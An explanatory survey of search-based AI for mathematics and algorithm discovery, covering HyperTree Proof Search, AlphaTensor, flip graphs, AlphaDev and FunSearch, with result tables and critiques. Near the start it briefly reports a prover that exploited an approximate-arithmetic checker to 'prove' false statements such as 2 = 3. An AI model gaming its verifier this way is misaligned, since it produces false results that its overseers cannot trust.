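The policy network learns only from the smallest proof found for each theorem. Lample and colleagues also tried AlphaZero's approach, which trains the policy on the search's visit counts at every well-visited node. It proved 51.6% of Metamath validation theorems, against 68.6% with smallest proofs, which is consistent with the earlier finding about noise in connection provers. This is probably because most tactics in a proof search don't lead to a proof, so their visit counts are a poor guide to which one is good. In Go,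 even a losing position has better and worse moves, and game results help the search distinguish them.

Equations also showed how much depends on the checker. An early version allowed approximate arithmetic for checking numerical facts, and the model learned to prove any statement. It proved 2 = 3 by applying exponentials to both sides until both numbers were too small to distinguish from zero. The team then restricted these checks to exact fractions.

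### How HyperTree Proof Search compared with GPT-f

The table gives results on test theorems whose statements the provers had not trained on. It includes HyperTree Proof Search both before online training, when the model had learned only from existing proofs, and after it.

| Test | Prover | Attempts per theorem | Goals expanded per attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | GPT-f (2020) | 32 | 256 | 56.2% |
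| Metamath | HyperTree, before online training | 32 | 10,000 | 61.2% |
| Metamath | HyperTree, after online training | 32 | 10,000 | 72.4% |
| miniF2F | GPT-f with curriculum (2022) | 64 | 512 | 36.6% |
| miniF2F | HyperTree, before online training | 64 | 5,000 | 35.3% |
| miniF2F | HyperTree, after online training | 64 | 5,000 | 41.0% |

Although the systems had equal numbers of attempts, HyperTree Proof Search could expand about forty times as many goals per attempt on Metamath and ten times as many on miniF2F. The table therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from the algorithm and how much from the larger search budget. The effect of online training is clearer because the budget was the same before and after it. Online training added 11 points on Metamath and nearly 6 on miniF2F.

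The 41.0% came from a model trained on the miniF2F validation statements, which have the same mix of sources as the test set. A model trained on Polu and colleagues' exercises, as GPT-f had been, reached 38.9% after one day (230 A100-days) and 40.6% after seven (1,620 A100-days). The one-day run beat GPT-f with about a ninth of GPT-f's training computation. Lample and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

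Their abstract gives larger figures, 82.6% on Metamath and 42% on the exercises. Both count theorems that the system solved at least once while training on those same statements. This is a reasonable measure for proving a given list of theorems, but it does not show how well the prover handles new ones.

Much of the computation later proved unnecessary. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained an open prover of the same general design from scratch with roughly a ninetieth as much, and it solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems in 16 attempts. The systems they compared used different versions of Lean and different search budgets.

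### The shortage of formal statements

By 2022 the search worked, but the supply of problems was becoming the limit. Lean's library had about 25,000 theorems available for training, and few of them resembled competition problems. The 327 exercises were a first attempt to fill the gap, but provers soon ran out of ones they could learn from. HyperTree Proof Search attempted each exercise about 250 times in one day and solved 110, then solved 29 more over the next six days. The remaining exercises were too hard, and there were too few of intermediate difficulty to help the prover work up to them.

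Writing more formal statements by hand is slow. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained person needs about 15 minutes to formalise a statement, and a reviewer needs about half that time to check it. At that rate, another 25,000 statements would take over 9,000 hours, or four to five years of full-time work for one person.

A theorem statement takes much less work to write than a proof, and expert iteration needs only statements. Polu and colleagues suggested generating statements automatically or machine-translating them from ordinary mathematical language. Lample and colleagues expected the existing collections to be insufficient in the long run and called for generating new theorems automatically, in the spirit of self-play. AlphaProof later trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

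## AlphaTensor and AlphaDev: finding algorithms as a single-player game, 2022 to 2023

The provers of 2022 ran short of practice problems, but a computer can easily generate solved ones for the search for matrix-multiplication algorithms. DeepMind used this in AlphaTensor, published in October 2022, which looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer scalar multiplications. AlphaDev, published in June 2023, looks for short machine-code programs, mainly ones that sort a few numbers. Both keep AlphaZero's policy network, value network and tree search, and train on their own games. Each game has a single player, whose score depends on the efficiency of the algorithm it builds.

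### Strassen's algorithm and tensor rank

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$ the schoolbook way takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result $C$. The top-left entry, for example, is $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
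m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5\\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

If $A$ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and $B$ has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. Then $c_{11} = 65 + 8 - 24 - 30 = 19$, which agrees with $1 \times 5 + 2 \times 7$.

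The formulas need more additions than the schoolbook method. But they never swap the order of an $a$ and a $b$, so the entries can themselves be large matrices, which take far more arithmetic to multiply than to add. Splitting two 1,024×1,024 matrices into quarters ten times leaves $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion. If a method multiplies $n \times n$ matrices with $R$ multiplications, applying it recursively to $N \times N$ matrices takes a number of operations that grows as $N^{\log_n R}$. Strassen's exponent is 2.81, compared with 3 for the schoolbook method.

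Every scheme of this kind is a way of splitting up one fixed *tensor*, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor is a 4×4×4 cube whose axes stand for the entries of $A$, $B$ and $C$. It has a 1 wherever the product of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $B$ is one of the terms summed to give an entry of $C$, as at position $(a_{12}, b_{21}, c_{11})$, and 0 everywhere else. It has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

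A *rank-one term* $u \otimes v \otimes w$ is a cube built from three vectors, with $u_i v_j w_k$ at position $(i,j,k)$. Each term describes one multiplication. The vector $u$ gives the mixture of $a$'s in the left factor, $v$ gives the mixture of $b$'s in the right factor, and $w$ gives the share of the product that goes into each $c$. Strassen's $m_5$ enters $c_{11}$ with a minus sign and $c_{12}$ with a plus sign, so its vectors are

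$$u = (1,1,0,0), \qquad v = (0,0,0,1), \qquad w = (-1,1,0,0).$$

The term has four non-zero entries. One of them, $a_{12}b_{22}$ in $c_{12}$, is correct, and the remaining three are errors that other terms cancel. For example, $m_3$ cancels the unwanted $a_{11}b_{22}$ in $c_{12}$. The seven terms add up to exactly the right cube.

The *rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it, so the rank of this tensor is the smallest number of multiplications a scheme of this kind needs. Finding the rank of an ordinary matrix is easy, but for three-dimensional tensors the problem is NP-hard. The 2×2 tensor has rank 7. For 3×3 matrices, mathematicians know only that the rank lies between 19 and 23.

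### The game and the player

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into a game called TensorGame. The state is a tensor, which at the start is the matrix-multiplication tensor. In each move the player picks vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$, and the game subtracts their term from the state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - u \otimes v \otimes w$$

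When the state reaches zero, the chosen terms add up to the original tensor and therefore form a correct algorithm. Each move has a reward of −1, so finding Strassen's algorithm scores −7 and finding the schoolbook method scores −8. If the player runs out of moves, it also receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor.

A good move can make the state look worse. The cube for 2×2 matrices has eight non-zero entries. Subtracting a schoolbook term always removes one, but subtracting Strassen's $m_5$ removes one and adds three others, which leaves ten. An agent that cleared as many entries as possible at each step could miss the shorter solution, so the agent needs a value estimate and lookahead.

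The game also has far more moves than Go. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every entry is 0 or 1, each move is one of $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) triples. AlphaTensor therefore searches over only a sample of moves, as Sampled MuZero does. The policy network generates each move piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence.

Two changes to the search suit a game without an opponent. The value network predicts a range of possible final scores, and the search uses the average of the best quarter of that range, because finding one excellent game matters more than playing many decent ones. Because the order of subtractions doesn't matter, different sequences of moves often reach the same tensor, and the search merges these duplicate positions.

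Fawzi and colleagues trained the networks on 5 million solved examples as well as on the program's own games. They made each example by drawing random vectors, forming terms from them and summing the terms, which gives a tensor with a known way to split it. Training on both the random tensors and the real targets worked much better than training on either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from matrix-multiplication ones. A tensor made from ten random terms may have a rank below ten, in which case the example uses more moves than necessary. *OpenTensor* (2024), a reproduction of AlphaTensor, changed how it generates examples to reduce this bias, and training converged faster.

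AlphaTensor also plays each game in a random *change of basis*, which rewrites the numbers in the tensor without changing its rank. A solution in the new basis converts back into an ordinary algorithm. Fawzi and colleagues typically prepared 100,000 such versions of each target, which gave AlphaTensor many different starting positions, and it needed to succeed in only one. The changes of basis also partly make up for the limited choice of coefficients (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for ordinary arithmetic), because a solution that uses only these numbers in one basis may need others when converted to the usual one.

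AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, but a single AlphaTensor network learned to multiply matrices of every shape up to 5×5, and training on all the shapes together improved the results. Training took a week. As with AlphaZero, most of the hardware was used to generate games, with 1,600 actors playing and 64 TPU cores updating the network.

### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49, and nobody had improved on that since 1969. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so an unwanted product that appears twice cancels out. With ordinary numbers, it would leave an error of twice that product. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only equalled Strassen's 49, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different ways to do so, where mathematicians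 had known one. AlphaEvolve later reached 48 for complex numbers.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's clearest gain was in multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one, where it cut the number of multiplications from 80 to 76. By combining its algorithms for small matrices, Fawzi and colleagues also improved the records for more than 70 larger shapes, with sides up to 12. These schemes have integer coefficients, so they also work modulo 2 and in any other number system.

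The team could change AlphaTensor's goal by changing its reward, and in one experiment they added a reward for algorithms that ran fast on a particular chip. The resulting algorithms used more additions than Strassen's and the same number of multiplications, but they ran faster because the compiler could merge more of their steps. They multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual methods on the same hardware, according to the AI news site ActuIA. An algorithm tuned for a GPU did less well on a TPU, and vice versa.

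AlphaTensor also found algorithms for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices by vectors. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these algorithms, generalised it by hand, and proved that the general method works for every size $n$ with $(n-1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications, about half as many as the best earlier method.

### Flip graphs: the same records without learning

Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) replied with *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$*, whose title includes the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. They gave a method for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's 96. They also had their own 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices.

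Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) explained their search later that year in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. It uses no neural network. It starts from a correct algorithm and changes it in small steps that keep it correct. The basic step, a *flip*, applies to any two multiplications that share a factor. For example, the schoolbook method computes $a_{11}b_{11}$, which goes into $c_{11}$, and $a_{11}b_{12}$, which goes into $c_{12}$. A flip replaces the first with $a_{11}(b_{11}+b_{12})$. This adds an unwanted $a_{11}b_{12}$ to $c_{11}$, so the second product, which still goes into $c_{12}$, must also be subtracted from $c_{11}$. The result is still correct and still has two multiplications.

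Occasionally a flip leads to a scheme with a redundant multiplication. If a scheme computes $ab$, $ab'$ and $a(b+b')$, it can drop the last one, because it is the sum of the other two. Kauers and Moosbauer call this a *reduction*. In their *flip graph*, the points are correct schemes and the links are flips and reductions. The search walks this graph at random, taking a reduction whenever one appears. For 2×2 matrices, Strassen's algorithm is eight steps away from the schoolbook method. For 3×3, more than 95% of walks of up to ten million steps reached 23 multiplications, the record since 1976, and none reached 22. A simple C program can take 100 million steps within minutes.

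For larger matrices, the search kept a pool of 20,000 schemes at each level and started new walks from them. The table compares the number of multiplications.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graph, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
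| 4×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

They ran the walks modulo 2, then tried to extend each scheme to modulo 4, modulo 8 and so on, until they could recover a version that works with ordinary numbers. None of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 multiplications extended even to modulo 4, so those savings seem to depend on 1 + 1 being 0.

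For 5×5 matrices, the random walks got stuck at 97 multiplications when they started from the schoolbook method, but reached the 95 in the table within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96. AlphaTensor's learned search had therefore found a region that the random walk could not reach alone. In every other case up to 5×5, however, the walk equalled or beat AlphaTensor with a far simpler method.

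I think the main reason is that every step of the walk is a correct algorithm, whereas AlphaTensor has to build one from nothing and finds out only at the end of a game whether its moves fit together. The walk requires a way to turn one solution into another with little computation, which matrix multiplication happens to have. Other methods without learning have been more limited. Solvers for logical constraints produced more than 17,000 schemes with 23 multiplications for 3×3 matrices, but Fawzi and colleagues thought this approach unlikely to scale to larger ones. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) proposes constraint programming instead, and criticizes AlphaTensor's complex architecture and multiple training phases.

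Later researchers favoured flips. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) describes two improvements: an extension that made every scheme reachable from every other and led to another 5×5 record, and a restriction of the walk to symmetric schemes that then improved the records for both 5×5 and 6×6. Most of these results therefore did not require reinforcement learning, though it was still useful for finding a starting point and for goals such as running time on a given chip.

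### AlphaTensor-Quantum

*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen et al., 2024) applied the game to quantum circuits. In an error-corrected quantum computer, T gates use most of the resources, and each needs about a hundred times as much as a basic two-qubit gate. After some preparation, the T gates in a circuit correspond to the terms of a tensor decomposition modulo 2 in which $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the same vector, so a decomposition with fewer terms gives a circuit with fewer T gates. Because each move is one vector instead of three, a circuit with $N$ qubits has $2^N$ possible moves instead of $2^{3N}$, and the team could handle up to 72 qubits.

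The reward also accounts for engineering shortcuts. Seven moves that together form a Toffoli gate, a common three-qubit operation, count as 2 instead of 7 because engineers have a more efficient way to build that gate. With these shortcuts, AlphaTensor-Quantum reduced the total count for a circuit that multiplies in a finite field with $2^{10}$ elements from 200 to 92. Across the sizes tested, the count grew at the same rate as in Karatsuba's method, a classical fast multiplication algorithm, although the starting circuits used a slower method.

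Ruiz and colleagues had to split circuits of more than 60 qubits into pieces, and older methods did better on several of these circuits. Without the shortcuts, AlphaTensor-Quantum needed 139 T gates for an 8-bit adder, against 129 for the best earlier method. *Lower T-count with faster algorithms* (2024) presents FastTODD, a conventional method that can handle larger circuits, and suggests using it to improve AlphaTensor-Quantum's solutions, as a simpler search had done with AlphaTensor's solution for 5×5 matrices.

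### AlphaDev and the assembly game

Programs that sort long lists usually break them into short pieces and call a small routine on each, so these routines run a huge number of times. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, searched for faster routines in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to what the processor does. Typical instructions copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result.

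In AlphaDev's game, a move adds one instruction to the program. The state is the program so far, together with the contents of memory and the processor's registers after running it on a set of test inputs. The reward has a correctness term, which compares the program's output with the sorted version of each test input, and a speed term, which either penalises each added instruction or uses the measured running time. For sorting three numbers, the tests cover every ordering. AlphaDev uses AlphaZero's search and has separate value outputs for correctness and running time, which worked much better than a single output when the aim was to reduce measured running time. The game is hard to explore because one wrong instruction can make the whole program incorrect.

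The team compared AlphaDev with *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that experts had already heavily optimised. "Sort 3" sorts exactly three numbers, and "VarSort3" sorts up to three.

| Routine | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev | Reduction in running time when optimised for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
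| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

The last column comes from separate runs that optimised measured time instead of length. The time savings are far smaller than the savings in instructions, partly because these routines branch, and a processor runs only the instructions on the branch it takes.

AlphaDev's Sort 3 uses one instruction fewer than the standard code. The network first puts the second and third values, $B$ and $C$, in order, so that $B \le C$. The standard code then computes the smallest value as $\min(A, B, C)$, but $\min(A, B)$ is enough because $C$ can't be smaller than $B$. For the inputs 5, 9 and 2, the first step gives 5, 2 and 9, and the smaller of 5 and 2 is 2, the smallest of the three. AlphaDev found a similar shortcut in a piece of the network for eight numbers. Given four numbers, AlphaDev's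 VarSort4 sorts the first three and then uses a simplified routine to put the fourth in its place, whereas the human version picks a separate network for each length.

### How much faster, and compared with what

The LLVM project's standard C++ library, which millions of developers use, adopted AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the library's sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. They say nobody had changed this part of the library for over a decade. AlphaDev also found a faster routine for hashing, which turns data into a short code for quick lookup. The routine was 30% faster on inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google's open-source Abseil library adopted it.

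The 70% can't come mainly from AlphaDev's shortcuts, because removing one instruction of 18, or four of 46, would save less than a tenth of the work. The 70% compares the new code with the library's old code, while the table above compares it with the best human-designed networks. Most of the gain probably came from replacing the old routines with modern branch-free ones, which experts already knew how to write. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports large speed-ups from using AlphaDev's networks in both methods, but it also doesn't isolate what AlphaDev added, because its baseline is a classical implementation without the networks.

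There is also doubt about whether the shorter Sort 3 is faster. Mankowitz and colleagues argued that code without branches takes less time when it has fewer instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, tested this with a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. After subtracting the overhead of the test, AlphaDev's version took about 6% longer. Neri thinks someone had very likely written the C++ routine before. This is one benchmark, and results may differ between processors, but it suggests that instruction count is a poor guide to speed when the difference is a single instruction.

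Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a simpler search could find the same programs. They replaced AlphaDev's learned search with a leading random-mutation method for optimising programs, giving it at least as much computing time and hardware. AlphaDev consistently did better when both started from scratch. In the worst case it examined 12 million programs, compared with 31 trillion for random mutation. They suggest that random mutation more easily gets stuck near mediocre programs.

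This is the opposite of the result for matrix multiplication, partly because a flip in a flip graph always produces another correct algorithm, while a random change to an assembly program usually breaks it. The test also covers only searches that start from scratch. The flip-graph walks began with a working algorithm, and people who want a faster sorting routine already have a working one too.

Assembly programs quickly become too long for this kind of search, a limitation that Mankowitz and Michi acknowledge. They say DeepMind was exploring whether AlphaDev could work directly in languages such as C++, where one line can replace many assembly instructions.

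## FunSearch: evolving programs with a language model, 2023

AlphaDev built its programs one assembly instruction at a time. By 2023, language models could write whole Python functions, and that December DeepMind published FunSearch, which uses a language model to improve short programs. The model writes candidate programs, a checker supplied by a person runs and scores them, and the best ones go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) say in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that the discoveries made with FunSearch were the first on established open problems to use a language model.

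FunSearch searches for a short program whose output is the solution, whereas AlphaTensor built a matrix-multiplication algorithm directly, choosing its terms one by one. A few lines of code can therefore represent a list of more than 200,000 vectors.

### Cap sets and priority functions

The main test was the cap set problem, which concerns points with $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find how large one can be. The card game SET uses the case $n = 4$. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three options each, and the largest collection without a line has 20 cards.

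In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five would complete a line. For example, (2,2) is on a line with (0,1) and (1,0), because each coordinate takes the values 0, 1 and 2. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension six.

FunSearch does not have the model write a whole program. The researchers wrote a fixed *skeleton*, which builds a cap set greedily. It goes through the points from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line with two points it has already kept. In outline:

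```python
def solve(n):
    kept = []
    for p in sorted(all_points(n), key=lambda p: priority(p, n), reverse=True):
        if makes_no_line(p, kept):
            kept.append(p)
    return kept
```

The model rewrites only `priority`. The starting version returns 0 for every point, so the skeleton simply takes the points in the order in which they are listed. If that order is 000, 001, 002, 010 and so on, it keeps exactly the points that have no 2 in them. Any point with a 2 completes a line with two earlier points, which one can find by changing all its 2s to 0s and then to 1s. That leaves $2^n$ points, or 8 in three dimensions, where the maximum is 9. A better function for three dimensions, written by hand as an illustration, is

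```python
def priority(p, n):
    x, y, z = p
    return 1 if (x*x + y*y) % 3 == z else 0
```

This gives priority 1 to nine points, such as (1,1,2) and (2,0,1). No three of them form a line, so the skeleton keeps all nine.

The skeleton also avoids flat scores. A greedy construction never completes a line, so every function that runs without error produces a valid cap set, and its size shows whether the function is better than the last one. Flip graphs have the same advantage.

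*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching over programs might work. One call to a language model usually takes vastly more computation than changing one element of a set, so a search over programs can test far fewer candidates. But the best mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code, while the many mediocre ones where a local search gets stuck may not. Several different programs can also produce the same optimal object, which makes it easier to find.

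### One round of FunSearch

FunSearch repeats the following steps, with many copies running in parallel.

1. The program database picks two stored versions of the function.
2. FunSearch writes them into a prompt in order of score, as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, followed by the header of an empty function called `priority_v2`.
3. The language model fills in the body of `priority_v2`.
4. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function on several inputs, such as dimensions 3 to 8, and combines the scores. It discards functions that crash, give invalid output or run out of time or memory.
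5. The database stores the new function with its scores.

The ordering suggests to the model that each version improves on the one before. Two examples worked better than one, and more than two added little.

To keep the search from settling on small variations of one program, FunSearch divides its database into *islands*, separate populations that start from the same initial function and evolve independently. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

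Within an island, programs with identical scores on every input form a *cluster*. Two functions that both produce cap sets of 9, 20 and 45 points in dimensions 3, 4 and 5 would share one. FunSearch first picks a cluster and then a program in it, so a hundred copies of the same idea do not crowd out a different one. It picks cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

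The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A cluster that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at $T = 1$ and 55 times as likely at $T = 0.25$. The temperature falls as the island fills with programs and resets to its starting value each time a fixed number have been added. Within a cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google language model trained on code, without changing its weights. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a stronger but slower one. They don't think Codey uses much information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

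### A larger cap set in dimension 8

The evolved functions matched the best known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7 and beat the record in dimension 8.

| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known before | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Mathematicians had built the 496-point set by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch found the 512-point set without any instructions for combining sets, but only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

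The winning function raises or lowers a point's priority depending on whether its coordinates match in certain pairs of positions, such as the second and the last. The researchers used this pattern to describe the set explicitly as four groups of 128 points. Some of its properties resemble those of the Hill cap, the optimal 112-point set in dimension 6.

### Cap set capacity

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If a cap set has $a$ points in $n$ dimensions, joining every pair of its points end to end gives a cap set of $a^2$ points in $2n$ dimensions. Repeating this gives growth by a factor of at least $a^{1/n}$ per dimension. The *capacity* is the best growth factor obtainable from any cap set in this way. Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, and Gijswijt had proved that it is at most 2.756. The record 512-point set in dimension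 8 did not improve the lower bound on the capacity, because it gives only $512^{1/8} \approx 2.18$, less than the 2.2180 already known.

The improvement came from *admissible sets*, which are sets of recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Each recipe is a list of $n$ entries, and each entry is 0, 1 or 2, which specifies which of three small cap sets to use in that position. All recipes have the same number $w$ of non-zero entries, and no two have them in exactly the same positions. To prevent lines in the combined set, any three recipes must have at least one position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a non-zero number. A *full* admissible set, written $I(n,w)$, has a recipe for every choice of $w$ positions.

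FunSearch first evolved a priority function that produces a full $I(12,7)$ with 792 recipes, which raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treats the twelve positions as four groups of three. They checked that rotating the positions within any group leaves the set unchanged. According to the paper's supplement, fewer than 1% of full $I(12,7)$ sets have this symmetry, yet three of the five runs found a full set, and all three sets have it.

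The researchers then searched only for symmetric sets. There are far fewer of these, so the search could reach higher dimensions. FunSearch found a full $I(15,10)$, with 3,003 recipes, and a partial set of 237,984 recipes for $n = 24$ and $w = 17$, about 69% of the full number. The partial set gave a bound of 2.2202, a result that depended on a person noticing a pattern in the code and changing the search.

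Two decades of work had moved the bound very little, and later mathematicians have improved it by more than FunSearch did.

| Year | Lower bound on capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | *X-evolve* |
| 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu |

Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, had shown that the six-dimensional cap sets used in this construction could not give a lower bound above about 2.233, whatever recipes were used. He did not expect a computer search for recipes to raise the bound significantly. FunSearch closed about a seventh of the gap between the previous bound and that limit. *X-evolve* (2025), another search that uses a language model, raised the bound by a further 0.0001 with longer recipes.

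Progress since then has come from new constructions. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that joining copies of one fixed cap set never gives the best possible growth, although their method improves the record only in the 452nd decimal place. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, allowed seven-dimensional building blocks to contain lines and arranged them so that the combined set contains none. Lu's bound exceeds FunSearch's by 0.0090, about four times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell's bound.

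FunSearch also improved a result on the Shannon capacity of graphs, which measures how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. For a cycle of eleven nodes, it found a set of 754 four-symbol messages that cannot be confused with one another, up from the previous record of 748.

### Bin packing

In online bin packing, a program must put each item into a bin of fixed capacity before seeing the next item. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are *first fit*, which uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores each bin. The item goes into the highest-scoring bin.

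One of the evolved functions in effect uses the tightest-fitting bin only when the fit is very close. It scores each bin, and the item goes to the bin with the highest score. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ units free, the score is $1000 - b(b-s)$, except that the tightest-fitting bin scores $s\,[1000 - b(b-s)] - (b-s)^4$. If an item of size 40 can go into a bin with 52 units free or one with 90, best fit chooses the first and leaves 12 units, which nothing can fill if the smallest item is 20. The evolved function gives the first bin −5,696 and the second −3,500, so it chooses the second and leaves 50 units. If the first bin had 42 units free, it would score 36,624 and get the item.

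The table shows the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. OR1 and OR4 are standard test sets, and OR4 has more items. The Weibull columns use item sizes that resemble those in real scheduling problems.

| Rule | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
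| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules did better on larger problems than on the sizes used in the search. However, FunSearch developed them for particular distributions of item sizes, while first fit and best fit are general rules, so the comparison favours FunSearch. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by random changes and selection, had already produced a few rules that beat best fit.

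*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) has since clearly improved on FunSearch's OR1 result by letting a language model write and run its own experiments before submitting a rule. In one run, the model found that 58% of the space wasted by best fit was in bins with fewer than 20 units left. Average excess on OR1 fell to between 2.9% and 4.1%, depending on the model, for at most $4.50 a run. Without experiments, the same system got 5.1% to 5.6%, about the same as FunSearch's rule.

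*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) also kept the division between a fixed program and an evolved function. People wrote the main algorithm for problems from Google's Hash Code contests, and FunSearch evolved the scoring function inside it.

### Samples and cost

Finding the full $I(15,10)$ set took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that reproducing such an experiment with StarCoder, an open model, would take two days on 15 GPUs and five CPU servers and cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. At the same price, the 140 attempts at dimension 8 would cost $112,000 to $196,000. *QUBE* (2024), a paper on a later method of the same kind, puts FunSearch's total at about 2.5 million samples, compared with fewer than 10,000 for most other methods that combine language models with evolution.

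The team tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time and searching for $I(15,10)$ again. Full FunSearch found the complete set in two of five runs, compared with one of five when each prompt contained only one earlier program. No run found it when any one of the skeleton, the evolving prompts or the islands was removed. The skeleton and the evolving prompts mattered most.

The researchers also replaced the language model with random code changes of the kind used in genetic programming. They tuned these changes with FunSearch's solutions in mind, and kept finding operations they had to add by hand. After more than 50 million programs, the best run was still at least 240 recipes short of the full set. This was better than they expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary search.

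### Does FunSearch belong to the AlphaGo line?

FunSearch keeps only AlphaZero's pairing of a learned proposer with an exact checker. It has no value network, tree search or weight updates.

| AlphaZero | FunSearch |
|---|---|
| Policy network trained on the search's results | Frozen language model |
| Value network that judges unfinished games | None; the evaluator scores only finished programs |
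| Tree of positions | Islands of scored programs |
| Results change the network's weights | Results change the prompt |

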